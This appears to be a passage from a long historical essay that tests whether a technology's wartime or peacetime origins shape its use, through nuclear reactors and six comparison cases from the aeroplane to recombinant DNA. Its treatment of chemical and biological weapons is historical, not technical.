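In April 1953 the Eisenhower administration cancelled Rickover's reactor for an aircraft carrier to save money. Thomas Murray, one of the five members of the Atomic Energy Commission, proposed turning it into a civilian plant. The Commission's reactor staff objected. Lawrence Hafstad, who ran reactor development, and his colleague Stuart McLain wanted to spend some months comparing designs, and hoped for a reactor large enough to compete with coal. On 16 June the commissioners met without staff and chose the carrier design, with Rickover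 in charge. No record of the discussion exists. In July they rejected another plea for a larger reactor as too big a technological step. Scientists from the national laboratories complained in August, and even the Secretary of the Navy said the Navy did not want to be involved in a project with no military purpose.

The commissioners' main reason was speed. Congress wanted to see a power reactor, and Murray thought building one mattered as much as the hydrogen bomb in the contest with the Soviet Union. Lewis Strauss, the Commission's chairman, later hoped the plant would beat a British station to become the world's first full-scale nuclear power plant.

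No reactor existed yet when the carrier was cancelled, although Yglesias writes that "they kept the reactor and used it to make electricity". The engineers also changed the design a good deal, although the American Nuclear Society's *A Small But Nagging Point* stresses how smoothly one project turned into the other. They dropped the features that a ship would have needed, and in 1955 they chose uranium oxide for most of the fuel, which most later power reactors also used. Yglesias is right about the reactor's naval origins, though, since its pumps, valves and steam generators were largely enlarged versions of submarine equipment.

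The plant, at Shippingport in Pennsylvania, reached its full output of 60 megawatts on 23 December 1957. It ran very well but was extremely expensive. Rickover put its operating costs at about 6.4 cents, compared with 0.6 cents for an average steam plant. Touran puts its capital cost at about ten times that of an equivalent fossil-fuel plant.

### How an early lead can win

Lock-in often results from increasing returns. The more plants of one design people build, the cheaper and more reliable the design becomes, which makes it more attractive to the next buyer. In *Nuclear Power Reactors*, Cowan (1990) argued that an inferior technology can take over a market this way, and that light-water reactors had done so. The Navy had adopted the light-water design early and spent heavily on developing it, so it was far ahead of other designs when power companies began to buy reactors.

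In an example with invented numbers, the first plant of design A costs 100 and the first plant of design B costs 80. For both designs, the cost of a plant falls by 20 per cent each time the number built doubles, so the *n*th plant costs as much as the first multiplied by 0.8 to the power log₂ *n*. If the same number of each has been built, B is a fifth cheaper. But a navy has already bought eight plants of design A before the first power company buys a plant.

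| Power companies' purchase | Cost if they have bought only A | Cost if they have bought only B |
|---|---|---|
| 1st | 49 | 80 |
| 2nd | 48 | 64 |
| 4th | 45 | 51 |
| 8th | 41 | 41 |
| 16th | 36 | 33 |

The first company sensibly picks A, which makes A even cheaper for the second. If all the companies chose B instead, they would spend about 70 more over the first seven purchases, break even on the eighth, and save money on every plant after that. No company wants to pay the extra 70 alone, because most of the benefit would go to its competitors. A government could pay it, but it would have to know in advance that B was better.

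In reality, the Navy and the Army had three pressurised water reactors running before Shippingport started. Public money then supported the design's civilian use. Duquesne Light, the Pittsburgh power company that ran Shippingport, contributed $5 million towards the reactor, and the government paid the rest. Hewlett and Duncan write that Westinghouse, which designed the reactor, published thousands of technical reports on it, and that hundreds of engineers attended seminars about it. In later projects the Commission supplied fuel and research to companies that built their own plants. Ten New England companies finished one of these, the Yankee plant in Massachusetts, for 23 per cent less than they had expected. In the mid-1960s General Electric and Westinghouse sold light water plants at fixed prices and lost heavily on them. Ten years after Shippingport opened, ten of the twelve large power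 reactors running in the United States used water to slow neutrons and carry away heat.

Cowan's account of how light water got ahead is convincing. Nuclear Engineering International also attributes the choice to forces outside the technology, and notes that gas-cooled reactors had at first looked likely to dominate. But the Commission's five-year plan of 1954 paid for work on five concepts, including alternatives to light water such as a sodium-cooled reactor and a breeder, which makes more fuel than it burns. The plan also included a boiling water reactor, a light water design that didn't come from a submarine and went on to win a large share of the market.

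It is much harder to show that light water was inferior. Cowan reports this as the prevailing opinion, but nobody has built a rival design in comparable numbers, so nobody knows what one would have cost after as much practice. If lock-in happened, it also prevented the experience with rival designs needed to judge whether it did any harm.

The rival designs that engineers did build had serious problems. The Navy put a sodium-cooled reactor in its second nuclear submarine, the *Seawolf*, but the reactor leaked and the Navy replaced it with a pressurised water one. Britain's second generation of gas-cooled reactors was notorious for delays, and the first station that the government ordered, in 1965, took until 1983 to produce power. Heavy water reactors can run on natural uranium, which makes it easier for a country to get plutonium without enrichment plants. India made the plutonium for its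 1974 nuclear test in a heavy water research reactor that Canada had supplied.

Yglesias prefers the molten salt reactor, in which the fuel is dissolved in hot liquid salt. He says it can't melt down, which is true in that its fuel is already liquid, but it can still leak. An experimental one at Oak Ridge ran from 1965 to 1969, and engineers later found cracks in the metal that had held the salt. Yglesias also says the Commission looked at molten salt for aircraft after developing the submarine reactor. According to Touran, though, the aircraft programme began alongside the naval one, lasted more than ten years and cost a billion dollars. So molten salt had a military start too, and it lost out partly because long-range missiles made a nuclear-powered bomber pointless.

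### Calder Hall and Obninsk

A Soviet nuclear power station at Obninsk began generating electricity in June 1954, and Calder Hall, in the north of England, began supplying the national grid in 1956. Yglesias calls Calder Hall the world's first nuclear power station. Obninsk produced only 5 megawatts, and the Nuclear Decommissioning Authority's *Decommissioning the world's first commercial nuclear power station* more precisely calls Calder Hall the first "industrial-scale" station on a national grid.

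Yglesias is right that Calder Hall existed mainly to make plutonium for bombs. Grace's Guide, an online history of British industry, traces it to a 1951 plan for a small pilot plant to make both power and plutonium. In 1952 the government decided to build a full-sized station instead, and during the design work the engineers shifted their priorities towards plutonium. A report reprinted in *The Engineer* in November 1955 describes the electricity as "a by-product". The operators had to shut the reactors down to change the fuel, which is a drawback in a power station.

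The British improved this design for civilian use, which is evidence that a military purpose does not permanently ruin a design. EBSCO's *First Commercial Nuclear Power Plant Opens* explains that operators of the later stations of this type could change the fuel while the reactor was running. The World Nuclear Association's *Nuclear Development in the United Kingdom* says that engineers optimised those stations for electricity and eventually made them ten times as large. The share of heat that they turned into electricity rose from 22 to 28 per cent, but this was still low, and the design found few buyers abroad.

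The Obninsk reactor was built for civilian use, but its design came from the Soviet reactors that made plutonium. Like them, it used graphite to slow the neutrons and water to carry away the heat. Soviet engineers later built much larger reactors on the same principle, including those at Chernobyl. The military start therefore influenced reactor design in all three countries, but differently in each, depending on whether the armed forces had wanted plutonium or an engine.

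### One agency for bombs and power

The Atomic Energy Commission was responsible for both making nuclear weapons and developing nuclear power. Private companies could not own reactors until Congress changed the law in 1954. Much of the technology was secret, and companies needed the Commission's permission even to study whether nuclear power might be profitable.

Weapons usually took priority. In the spring of 1952, during the Korean War, Hafstad insisted that his reactor staff and contractors concentrate on plutonium, and left studies of power reactors to private industry. Some of the Commission's later ideas for peaceful uses were odd. Under Project Chariot, which Yglesias describes, it proposed to dig a harbour in Alaska with five hydrogen bombs. Local people were worried about radiation, and nobody could explain why a harbour was needed there.

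The 1954 law told the Commission both to promote nuclear power and to regulate its safety. In 1974 Congress abolished the Commission and created a separate Nuclear Regulatory Commission, largely because critics thought an agency that promoted reactors would be too lenient with them. In the twenty years between, critics accused the Commission, which came out of the bomb programme, of leniency more often than of strictness. This weakens Yglesias's argument that the military inheritance made the rules too strict. West Germany and Japan also wrote special laws for nuclear power, though they never had nuclear weapons. Radioactivity is probably enough reason for a government to write such laws.

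Secrecy probably slowed private companies before 1954, but it did less lasting damage than it might have. Because the Shippingport reactor had no military use, the Atomic Energy Commission could publish everything about it, which helped light-water reactors spread.

People do associate nuclear power with bombs, but it is difficult to measure how strongly. Yglesias cites surveys in which support for nuclear power rises when the question mentions generating electricity. This may be because people otherwise think of weapons or, as his source also suggests, because the wording reminds them of a benefit. He also says that the German movement against nuclear power gained much of its momentum from protests against American Pershing missiles. But those protests followed NATO's December 1979 decision to deploy the missiles, and thousands of people had already occupied the site of a planned power station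 at Wyhl in 1975. Many of them were local farmers and winegrowers worried about their land.

### High costs and the French fleet

American nuclear power lost its appeal in the 1970s mainly because it became expensive. The military start explains only part of the expense, even at Shippingport. Hewlett and Duncan report that the estimate for the nuclear part of that plant rose from $37.7 million to $55 million. The worst increase was in installation, which went from $3.2 million to $12.8 million after late deliveries, shortages of skilled welders and months of overtime. The estimates for the reactor core and other components had not risen unusually fast. Later American plants had similar trouble on a larger scale, along with changing safety rules, high interest rates and slower growth in electricity demand.

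These rising costs are also a problem for the theory of lock-in, which assumes that a design gets cheaper with practice. Light water reactors in the United States mostly got more expensive after the late 1960s. Practice may still have kept them cheaper than an unfamiliar rival design would have been, but the effect of learning was clearly much weaker than in the example with designs A and B.

France is the best evidence against Yglesias. Its atomic energy agency worked on both weapons and power, as the American one did. Gabrielle Hecht's *Political Designs* argues that two of the country's early graphite reactors were political as well as technical objects. The agency built one at Marcoule, mainly for plutonium, and the state electricity company built the other at Chinon for power. In 1969 the government gave up on graphite for new power stations and turned to the American pressurised water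 reactor, built under licence from Westinghouse. After the oil crisis of 1973 it ordered dozens of them, and by 1990 they supplied about three-quarters of the country's electricity.

France had a military programme, a joint agency and a reactor descended from a submarine's, yet it built the kind of fleet that Yglesias thinks the military start prevented. It also had a single state-owned buyer, a standard design and little oil or gas of its own, and these seem to have mattered more than the military start. But Arnulf Grubler found in 2010 that French reactors also became more expensive as the programme went on, although figures from the state auditors later suggested a much gentler rise.

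The war also sped up the development of nuclear power. It paid for the first reactor, in 1942, and for the plants that could enrich uranium. In peacetime the money would have had to come from elsewhere. A civilian start was possible, since Joliot-Curie's team in Paris was already hoping to raise funds for industrial power in 1939, but large-scale development would have been harder to fund. Even in 1953, after all the wartime spending, Murray told Congress that none of the 27 companies interested in atomic energy could afford to develop a large power reactor alone. Without the war, the first commercial plants might easily have come twenty years later. Yglesias accepts a delay in exchange for a sounder industry, but a delay that long could have done considerable harm. France would have had no proven reactor to order in 1974 and would probably have burned more coal.

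Peace might still have led to the same reactor. The US Navy was interested in nuclear submarine engines before the war. It would have moved slowly on a peacetime research budget, but it would still have wanted a small reactor that could run for a long time without air, and it would have been willing to pay far more for one than any power company.

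## 1903 to 1992: six other technologies that arrived in war or in peace

Testing premise 4, that transformative technologies tend to emerge in bad conditions, requires cases besides nuclear weapons. This section compares six: the aeroplane, poison gas, nerve agents, penicillin, the electronic computer and recombinant DNA. The relevant facts about each are who discovered it and why, who paid for it, whether there was a war or a feared rival, what its first large use was, how long harmful use took to begin, and what restrained that use. The cases are well documented and varied enough to help show how conditions matter, but they are not a random sample.

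### The aeroplane

Wilbur and Orville Wright first flew a powered aeroplane on 17 December 1903, when the United States was at peace. They paid for the work from the profits of their bicycle business and later put the cost at under $1,000. In 1898, the year of the war with Spain, the War Department had given $50,000 to Samuel Langley, head of the Smithsonian Institution, to build an aeroplane. His machine crashed into the Potomac for the second time nine days before the Wrights flew.

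The Wrights expected armies to be their main customers. They offered the aeroplane to the American and British governments in 1905, and the US Army bought one in 1909 for $30,000. Orville wrote in 1917 that they had thought their invention would make further wars practically impossible, because neither side could surprise the other if both had scouts in the air.

The first bombing from an aeroplane took place on 1 November 1911, during Italy's war with the Ottoman Empire in Libya. Lieutenant Giulio Gavotti threw four grapefruit-sized grenades over the side, apparently without hurting anyone. An international declaration of 1899 had banned dropping explosives from the air, but only for five years, and Italy, France and Germany did not sign the renewed version of 1907.

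The first bombs fell just under eight years after the first flight. Large-scale killing from the air took much longer. Britain sent about 60 aeroplanes to France in August 1914 and built about 55,000 over the next four years, but most could carry very little. German airships and aeroplanes killed about 1,400 people in Britain during the First World War. In July 1943, British and American bombers killed well over 30,000 people in Hamburg in little more than a week.

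Governments had tried to agree on limits in the meantime. Lawyers drafted rules for air warfare at The Hague in 1923, but no government ratified them. When President Roosevelt asked the warring countries not to bomb civilians in September 1939, Britain and Germany agreed, but a year later they were bombing each other's cities. The peaceful start probably explains little of the forty-year delay, because early aircraft engines were too weak for bombing on that scale.

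War also helped civil aviation. Several of the first European airlines flew converted bombers after 1918, and the industry that now carries billions of passengers a year grew out of factories the war had enlarged. The aeroplane fits badly with the idea that a technology keeps the character of its first few years. Two hobbyists invented it in peacetime, armies then paid for most of its early growth, and it came to be widely used for both warfare and everyday travel.

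### Poison gas and ammonia

The German army needed no new discovery to start gas warfare. Chemists had known about chlorine since 1774, and by 1914 German companies were making it in bulk for dyes and bleach. By the end of that year the war in the west had stalled in the trenches, and the army was willing to try unusual ideas.

One of these came from Fritz Haber, who directed the Kaiser Wilhelm Institute for Physical Chemistry in Berlin. Friedrich and James, in *From Berlin-Dahlem to the Fronts of World War I*, call him the driving force behind German chemical warfare. He had help from the industrialist Carl Duisberg, who, according to the Western Front Association's *Professor Fritz Haber*, had urged the army to use gas from the start of the war and had begun testing chemicals at his own expense.

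On 22 April 1915, German troops released 150 tons of chlorine near Ypres in Belgium. Schmaltz, Wolf and colleagues, in *One Hundred Years of Chemical Warfare*, count at least 1,000 dead and 4,000 injured. Older accounts often give 5,000 dead, which most specialists now think is too high. According to the Max Planck Society's *Science in the First World War*, Fritz Haber turned his whole institute over to gas research. From 1916 the institute reported directly to the army's high command, and the Berlin institutes eventually had as many as 1,500 staff.

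Haber's recruits included Otto Hahn, who later discovered fission, and James Franck, who later signed the report against bombing Japan without warning. Hahn recalled in his memoirs that he objected to gas because international agreements banned it. Haber answered that the French had already used it, which was an exaggeration, since they had used tear gas. He also said that gas would save lives by ending the war sooner, and defenders of the atomic bombings said the same of the bomb thirty years later.

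Friedrich and James say that the gas attack at Ypres broke international law. German officials argued that it was legal because the 1899 declaration mentioned only projectiles and the army had used cylinders. The law did not restrain either side for long. Bunsen-Magazin's *Haber at 150* (2019) recounts that the outrage was immediate but brief. Within months the Allies were using gas too, and both sides eventually called it a "humane weapon".

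Gas killed perhaps 90,000 soldiers in the First World War, about one per cent of all the military dead. More than half of that total is an estimate for the Russian army, which kept poor records. Better masks did more than any agreement to limit the deaths. The Geneva Protocol of 1925 banned the use of gas but allowed countries to keep stocks, and Italy used gas in Ethiopia ten years later.

Of these six cases, poison gas best supports premise 1. Chlorine was available for 141 years before it became a major weapon, less than nine months after the First World War began. Neither the chemical nor chemists' knowledge of its effects on the lungs had changed.

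Haber's other achievement, a way to make ammonia from nitrogen in the air, came in peacetime. BASF, a German company, opened the first plant in 1913, mainly to make fertiliser. Then the British blockade cut Germany off from the Chilean nitrates it needed for explosives. According to the Fritz Haber Institute, explosives were the main use of the process at the time and the reason it was expanded to an industrial scale. Since artillery killed far more soldiers than gas did, ammonia probably did more harm in the war than chlorine.

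Yet ammonia became one of the most useful products in history. Ertl (2017) puts output at about 140 million tons a year, 90 per cent of which goes into fertiliser, and estimates that a third of the world's population would starve without it. A war expanded the industry to make explosives, but farmers still used its ammonia afterwards. It helped that explosives and fertiliser use the same ammonia, so nobody had to redesign the product.

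### Nerve agents

Gerhard Schrader, a chemist at the German company IG Farben, was looking for insecticides. On 23 December 1936, a spilled drop of a compound he had just made shrank his pupils, restricted his breathing and gave him a headache. According to *Organophosphate Chemical Nerve Agents, Oxidative Stress, and NADPH Oxidase Inhibitors*, a 1935 government ordinance required his company to report the incident to the War Office. The compound became known as tabun, the first modern nerve agent. *Advances in toxicology and medical treatment of chemical warfare nerve agents* dates its synthesis to 1938, but most accounts give 1936.

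Germany was at peace in 1936, and nobody had asked Schrader for a weapon, but the government was rearming and had made sure the army would hear about discoveries like his. In Britain in 1952, the chemist Ranajit Ghosh prepared another insecticide, amiton, and military chemists later developed a second family of nerve agents from related compounds. Insecticide research therefore led to nerve agents in two very different countries, which suggests that the discovery did not depend on the Nazi government. In both countries, what the government did with the discovery depended on rivalry with other states.

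Germany built factories to make nerve agents and filled shells and bombs with them. *Simple Chemical and Cholinesterase Methods for the Detection of Nerve Agents* puts its output by 1945 at at least 12,000 tons of tabun and about 60 tons of sarin, which Schrader's team had prepared in 1938. The weapons were secret, and the Allies had nothing like them. Germany never used nerve agents in battle, even though it was losing the war, its leaders had few scruples, and the Allied troops in Normandy had no protection against them.

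Historians have suggested several reasons. One is that Adolf Hitler disliked gas because British troops had gassed him in 1918. *Overall View of Chemical and Biochemical Weapons* lists this as a possibility, but *The Nazis Developed Sarin Gas but Hitler Was Afraid to Use It* finds little or no solid evidence for it. Hitler's government murdered enormous numbers of people with gas in the death camps, as the University of Texas at Austin's *The Military Conflict* points out, so he had no general moral objection to gas. He may still have personally dreaded its use on the battlefield, but nobody has shown that this affected a decision.

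A second explanation is that Germany had no need for gas while it was winning. This works well up to 1942, though large-scale production of tabun had barely started by then. It cannot explain the last two years of the war.

Fear of retaliation is the most persuasive explanation for those years. The major powers together held more than 400,000 tons of chemical weapons, mostly mustard gas and similar agents, and the Allies could make more than Germany could. By 1944 the Allies also controlled the air, so German cities would have suffered badly in an exchange of gas attacks. Trench Art's *Lessons From the Deadliest Chemical War That Didn’t Happen* adds a more specific worry, which Hermann Göring mentioned at the Nuremberg trials, that a gas attack would have crippled the German army's transport because it relied on horses to move supplies.

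A meeting in May 1943 suggests that this fear rested partly on a mistake. Albert Speer took Otto Ambros, a chemist who ran much of IG Farben's gas work, to see Hitler. According to Speer's memoirs, as quoted by HistoryNet, Ambros warned that the Allies could produce far more mustard gas than Germany. Hitler replied that Germany had a monopoly on tabun, and Ambros disagreed. At his trial, Ambros testified that he had told Hitler other countries could soon copy the new agents and outproduce Germany. By one common account, German chemists had noticed that American journals had stopped publishing on related compounds. The Americans were actually keeping quiet about the insecticide DDT.

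Speer and Ambros had good reasons to present themselves as the men who prevented gas warfare, so their accounts deserve some suspicion. Those at the same meeting also discussed expanding tabun production. But their story fits the military situation, and Germany would have faced retaliation with mustard gas even if Ambros had been wrong about everything else.

If the story is roughly true, the Germans may have refrained from using tabun because they overestimated a rival. The Americans also overestimated a rival, but this led them to hurry to build the atomic bomb. Both sides already had large stocks of gas, so the rival's supposed weapon gave the Germans a reason to leave things as they were. A perceived race can therefore lead countries to hurry or to hold back, depending on how far the weapons have got.

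The explanation that governments held back for fear of retaliation also fits the cases in which they did use gas. Japan used older chemical weapons in China, which could not respond with chemical weapons of its own. Iraq was the first country to use nerve agents in battle, at Majnoon in February 1984, against an Iranian army that had no comparable weapons. *Advances in toxicology* reports that more than 300 people died there within half an hour. Iraqi chemical attacks poisoned over 100,000 people during the war, many of them with mustard gas. By 1984, nerve agents had existed for 47 years, and the United States and the Soviet Union had each made more than 16,000 tons of them without using them on each other.

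### Penicillin

The Second World War also produced penicillin, which almost everyone is glad to have. In London in 1928, Alexander Fleming noticed that a stray mould had killed the bacteria around it on a culture dish. *Drugs That Changed Society* describes how much luck this involved, including an unusual cold spell that let the mould grow first. Fleming published the result in 1929, but he could not purify the penicillin, and few people paid attention. Howard Florey and Ernst Chain took up the work at Oxford shortly before the war, with money from the Medical Research Council and the Rockefeller Foundation. Chain later insisted that their interest had been purely scientific.

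By 1941 the Oxford team had treated a few patients but could make only tiny amounts of penicillin. Florey and his colleague Norman Heatley flew to the United States that summer to get help. *The Discovery of Penicillin* reports that they rubbed the mould into their coats in case somebody stole the vial. At a government laboratory in Peoria, Illinois, researchers found that the mould did much better in a waste product of corn processing. They also found a strain on a mouldy cantaloupe that made six times as much penicillin as Fleming's.

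Two wartime agencies then organised production, aiming to have enough for the invasion of France. *Alexander Fleming* describes a joint effort by government, universities and over twenty companies, which shared more technical information than ever before. American output rose more than 300-fold, from about 21 billion units in 1943 to about 6.8 trillion in 1945.

Earlier peacetime work made this possible. *Antibiotic Resistance and the Biology of History* notes that American companies already grew moulds in large vats to make citric acid for soft drinks and canned food. Pfizer had done so since 1919. *What's in a Name?* also credits the brewing industry. The government therefore had a head start that Leslie Groves lacked with uranium, because no company had ever separated isotopes on a large scale.

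The war held penicillin back in Britain, where companies lacked workers and raw materials and German bombers were attacking the factories. Penicillin therefore needed American industry, as the atomic bomb did.

The Allies also treated penicillin production as a secret. When German officials asked the Pasteur Institute in Paris for Fleming's strain, they received one that made no penicillin, although Fleming had sent a culture to a German doctor in the 1930s. The war therefore gave penicillin nearly everything it gave the bomb, including government money, urgency, secrecy and an enemy who wanted the same thing. The result was good because the army wanted wounded soldiers to recover, and civilians with infections wanted the same treatment.

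The main harm came from overuse, which helps resistant bacteria spread. Fleming warned about resistance in his 1945 Nobel lecture. By 1948 the bacteriologist Mary Barber found that more than half the staphylococcus infections she tested at one London hospital resisted penicillin. Some of the overuse was avoidable and might count as misuse, but doctors and farmers did most of it in peacetime, and introducing the drug in peacetime would have done little to prevent it.

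### The electronic computer

Historians disagree about who built the first electronic computer, and the answer affects whether the computer counts as a wartime invention. John Atanasoff and Clifford Berry began an electronic machine for solving equations at Iowa State College in 1939, when the United States was at peace. Atanasoff left for war work in 1942, and the machine never fully worked. In Britain, Tommy Flowers of the Post Office built Colossus to help break German codes, and codebreakers were using it by February 1944. Colossus could do only a narrow range of jobs, and the British government kept it secret until the 1970s.

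The usual American candidate is ENIAC, which John Mauchly and Presper Eckert built at the University of Pennsylvania. Mauchly had become interested in fast calculation before the war because he wanted to study the weather. In June 1943 the US Army agreed to pay for the machine because it needed tables telling gunners how to aim. A person with a desk calculator took many hours to work out the path of a single shell, and ENIAC could do it in about half a minute. It ended up costing nearly half a million dollars. In 1973 a judge ruled that Mauchly had taken some of its main ideas from Atanasoff.

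As with nuclear physics, the war did not help everyone in computing. The German engineer Konrad Zuse completed a working computer with telephone relays in 1941. He recalled that the authorities refused to fund an electronic version because his colleague Helmut Schreyer had estimated it would take two years to build, and they expected to win the war before then.

ENIAC was built to calculate artillery firing tables, but it was finished too late to be used against Germany or Japan. Its first major job, in December 1945, was to calculate for Los Alamos whether Edward Teller's early hydrogen bomb design would work. The results seemed encouraging, but the calculation left out important effects. In 1950 Stanislaw Ulam and a colleague calculated by hand that the design would probably fail, and a new run on ENIAC supported their conclusion. Electronic computers then helped develop the design that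 worked.

In the spring of 1950, a team of meteorologists also used ENIAC to make the first computer weather forecasts, which was close to what Mauchly had originally wanted. The Census Bureau took delivery of a commercial machine from Eckert and Mauchly's company in 1951. Within a few years IBM was selling hundreds of computers to insurance companies and banks, although military contracts still paid for much of its research.

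Whether the computer's first use was misuse depends on one's view of the hydrogen bomb. No calculation on ENIAC killed anyone, though people who opposed the weapon in 1949 would presumably have preferred that the machine not be used to develop it. Even if that use was misuse, it did not determine what computers were for, because a computer, unlike a submarine reactor, can easily be reprogrammed for another purpose.

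### Recombinant DNA

Recombinant DNA is DNA that scientists have joined from different organisms. Paul Berg's group at Stanford produced some in the early 1970s to study how genes work in animal cells. In 1973 Herbert Boyer and Stanley Cohen developed a simpler method of copying such DNA in bacteria. Public research grants paid for most of the work, and relations between the United States and the Soviet Union were improving at the time. Scientists were more worried about its dangers at this early stage than they were with any other technology in this section.

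Their concern began with Berg's plan to put DNA from a virus that could cause tumours in animals into *E. coli*, a bacterium that lives in the human gut. In June 1971 another biologist, Robert Pollack, telephoned Berg to ask why. Berg dropped the plan a few months later, according to Cobb (2025) in *The Curious Incident of Crick in the Night-Time and Other Asilomar Enigmas*. According to *A Controversy On Tape*, Berg's team carried out the experiment, but Cobb's account agrees with Berg's own recollections.

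As the argument spread, some scientists objected to precautions. *Asilomar, Gene Cloning's Origins, and Its Commercial Fate* quotes Francis Black of Yale, who complained at an earlier meeting that precautions meant losing time and grants, and that controlling cancer was worth some risk. But in July 1974 Berg and ten colleagues published a letter asking scientists to postpone certain experiments until they understood the hazards. The Scientist's *Another Asilomar?* describes this voluntary moratorium as widely accepted. It went further than the secrecy pact that Leo Szilard had failed to arrange in 1939. Most of the scientists who mattered worked in friendly countries and feared an accident in their own laboratories, and nobody expected a war within the year.

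#### What Asilomar covered

About 150 people met at Asilomar in California from 24 to 27 February 1975. They agreed to resume most of the research under safety rules that were stricter for experiments likely to be more dangerous. Scientists would contain the riskier experiments in special laboratories and use weakened bacteria that could not survive outside. The US National Institutes of Health turned these ideas into guidelines that were compulsory for institutions it funded. Private companies followed them voluntarily, as Imperiale and Casadevall (2025) note in *Two golden anniversaries in the biological sciences*. Both researchers call the result a remarkable success because it led to human insulin, vaccines and pest-resistant crops, and they think the original fears were greatly overstated.

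The organisers left out the ethics of altering human genes, a subject that had dominated a 1971 discussion in Sicily of Berg's plans. Berg had wanted to avoid it. They also left out biological weapons. David Baltimore, one of the organisers, told the opening session that recombinant DNA was "possibly the most potent technology for biological warfare" but that the meeting would not deal with that use.

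One working group had written a statement asking governments to ban genetically altered organisms for military purposes. The organisers left it out of the conference's declaration. Baltimore explained that some participants saw the matter as a philosophical question about freedom of inquiry. Berg then offered a vaguer statement that some experiments should not be done with the containment then available, and nearly everyone accepted it. Matthew Meselson, a molecular biologist who had helped persuade President Nixon to give up biological weapons, did not attend the conference.

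In *Read an excerpt from Annie Jacobsen’s Biological War* (Jacobsen, 2026), Baltimore explains that he and his colleagues had naively believed that everyone was keeping to a treaty against biological weapons. But Cobb found in records from 1975 that, soon after Asilomar, Baltimore said at a meeting that a treaty would be a good idea, and an American arms control official rang to tell him that one already existed. The 1975 records are more reliable than a later memory, and they suggest that some of the organisers knew very little about the subject they had excluded.

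#### The Soviet programme

The treaty was the Biological Weapons Convention, which countries signed in April 1972 and which came into force a month after Asilomar. It banned developing or possessing biological weapons but had no inspection system. The Soviet Union was already planning to break the treaty when it signed.

Leitenberg (2014), in *The Biological Weapons Program of the Soviet Union*, dates the decision to the end of 1971, when the Communist Party's Central Committee approved a huge expansion of a programme that had begun in 1928. Zilinskas (2016), in *The Soviet Biological Weapons Program and Its Legacy in Today's Russia*, puts the decision between 1969 and 1971 and the start at about 1972. On either account, the Soviet government committed itself before Boyer and Cohen published their method. Jacobsen thinks the scientists at Asilomar should have discussed biological warfare.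 Perhaps they should have, but they met more than three years too late to affect this decision.

The main promoter was a biochemist, Yuri Ovchinnikov, who knew how far Soviet biology had fallen behind. Former weapons scientists credited him with saying that nobody would pay for ten medicines, but "offer one weapon and you'll get full support". Zilinskas admits the quotation may be apocryphal. Several of the scientists he and Leitenberg interviewed thought Ovchinnikov had little interest in weapons and mostly wanted money and influence for his field.

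One defector, Vladimir Pasechnik, had heard that Ovchinnikov modelled his proposal on a 1938 memorandum in which a physicist urged Stalin to build nuclear weapons. The date is almost certainly wrong, since nobody knew of fission until that December. Still, the story shows that people in the programme saw the bomb as a precedent for getting a government to pay for science.

The other argument for the Soviet programme was fear of the United States. Nixon had ended the American programme in November 1969, and workers destroyed the weapons in front of reporters. Soviet officials told their scientists that the American programme was continuing in secret. American agencies had made this claim easier to believe by using a double agent to feed Soviet intelligence false reports of a hidden programme, until officials stopped them in 1971. Leitenberg calls this incomprehensibly foolish but concludes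 from his interviews that it did not affect the Soviet decision.

It is unclear how many Soviet leaders believed the American programme was continuing. Zilinskas thinks that senior intelligence officers must have known it had ended, and that they routinely exaggerated threats to obtain money. Much of his account is inference, because the Soviet documents are still secret. If he is right, the perceived race was partly a pretext used by people who wanted the Soviet programme for other reasons. Whether the fear was sincere makes little difference to the tendency reading, because rivalry secured the funding either way. It matters more for prevention, because proof that America had stopped would not have swayed officials who already knew.

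At its height the programme had 40 to 50 facilities and could have made thousands of tons of agents within a year. In 1979 anthrax escaped from a military site at Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. Genetic engineering contributed less to the weapons than one might expect. Cobb writes that the Soviet Union applied it successfully to weapons development, but Leitenberg reports that the stockpile in 1990 still consisted of unmodified strains. Both can be true if the new strains had not left the laboratory. President Yeltsin admitted to the programme in 1992 and promised to close it, but Russia never let outsiders inspect its military laboratories, so they don't know whether it fully ended.

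Imperiale and Casadevall say that no country is known to have attacked another with a biological agent in the fifty years since the Biological Weapons Convention took effect, and they give the treaty much of the credit. It is doubtful that the treaty kept the Soviet Union, which had the largest arsenal, from using its weapons. Soviet leaders ignored the ban on having them and intended them mainly for a major war that never came.

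Recombinant DNA therefore counts both for and against the argument from conditions. It emerged in fairly good conditions, scientists dealt sensibly with the danger they could see, and most people have only benefited from it. But those good conditions were in California, and in Moscow the same discovery looked like something a rival might use first.

### The six cases and the fission bomb

In the table, a dagger (†) marks entries that historians would dispute. Some disputes are about fact, such as who built the first computer, and others are about definitions. The 1970s were peaceful if peace means the absence of a world war, but the United States was still fighting in Vietnam when Berg began his work. The figures for time to harmful use run from the discovery unless the entry gives another starting point. A different starting point can change them greatly, as with the two figures for poison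 gas.

| Technology | Discovered by, and why | Who paid for development | War or feared rival | First large use | Time to harmful use | Main restraint |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fission bomb | Hahn and Strassmann, 1938; a chemical puzzle | US government | World war; fear of a German bomb | Hiroshima and Nagasaki, 1945 | 6 years 8 months, if the bombings were misuse† | None in 1945; later deterrence, taboo and luck† |
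| Aeroplane | Wright brothers, 1903; to fly, and to sell the machine | The inventors, then armies | Peace, with rivalry in Europe† | First World War | 8 years to the first bomb; about 40 to the destruction of whole cities | Weak engines at first; agreements did little† |
| Poison gas | Chlorine known from 1774; ordinary chemistry | Chemical companies, then the German army | World war | Ypres, 1915† | 141 years from discovery; under 9 months from the outbreak of war | Masks, then fear of retaliation† |
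| Nerve agents | Schrader, 1936; insecticides | IG Farben, then the German army | Peace, but Germany was rearming† | Iraqi attacks on Iran, from 1984 | 47 years | Fear of retaliation† |
| Penicillin | Fleming, 1928; accident | Charities, then the US and British governments | World war; secrecy towards Germany | Allied wounded, 1943 to 1945 | Resistance from overuse by 1948† | Little at first; later limits on prescribing |
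| Electronic computer | Atanasoff, Flowers, or Mauchly and Eckert†; equations, codes and gunnery | US Army and British government† | World war | Codebreaking, 1944; hydrogen bomb calculations, 1945† | Almost none, if designing the hydrogen bomb counts† | None specific to computers |
| Recombinant DNA | Berg, Boyer and Cohen, 1971 to 1973; gene research | Public research grants | Cold War, with tension easing† | Insulin and other medicines, from 1982 | No known attack; Soviet weapons work from the early 1970s† | Laboratory guidelines; the effect of the weapons treaty is unclear† |

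## What historians of technology concluded, and whether there is a tendency

Penicillin came out of the same war as the atomic bomb, while nerve agents were discovered during a peacetime search for insecticides, so any link between a technology's origins and its use must be fairly loose. Historians, sociologists and political theorists have argued about that link for decades, mostly without asking whether transformative technologies tend to arrive in bad conditions. Their work is relevant first to premise 1, that the conditions in which a technology emerges shape its use.

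### Early choices and intractable technologies

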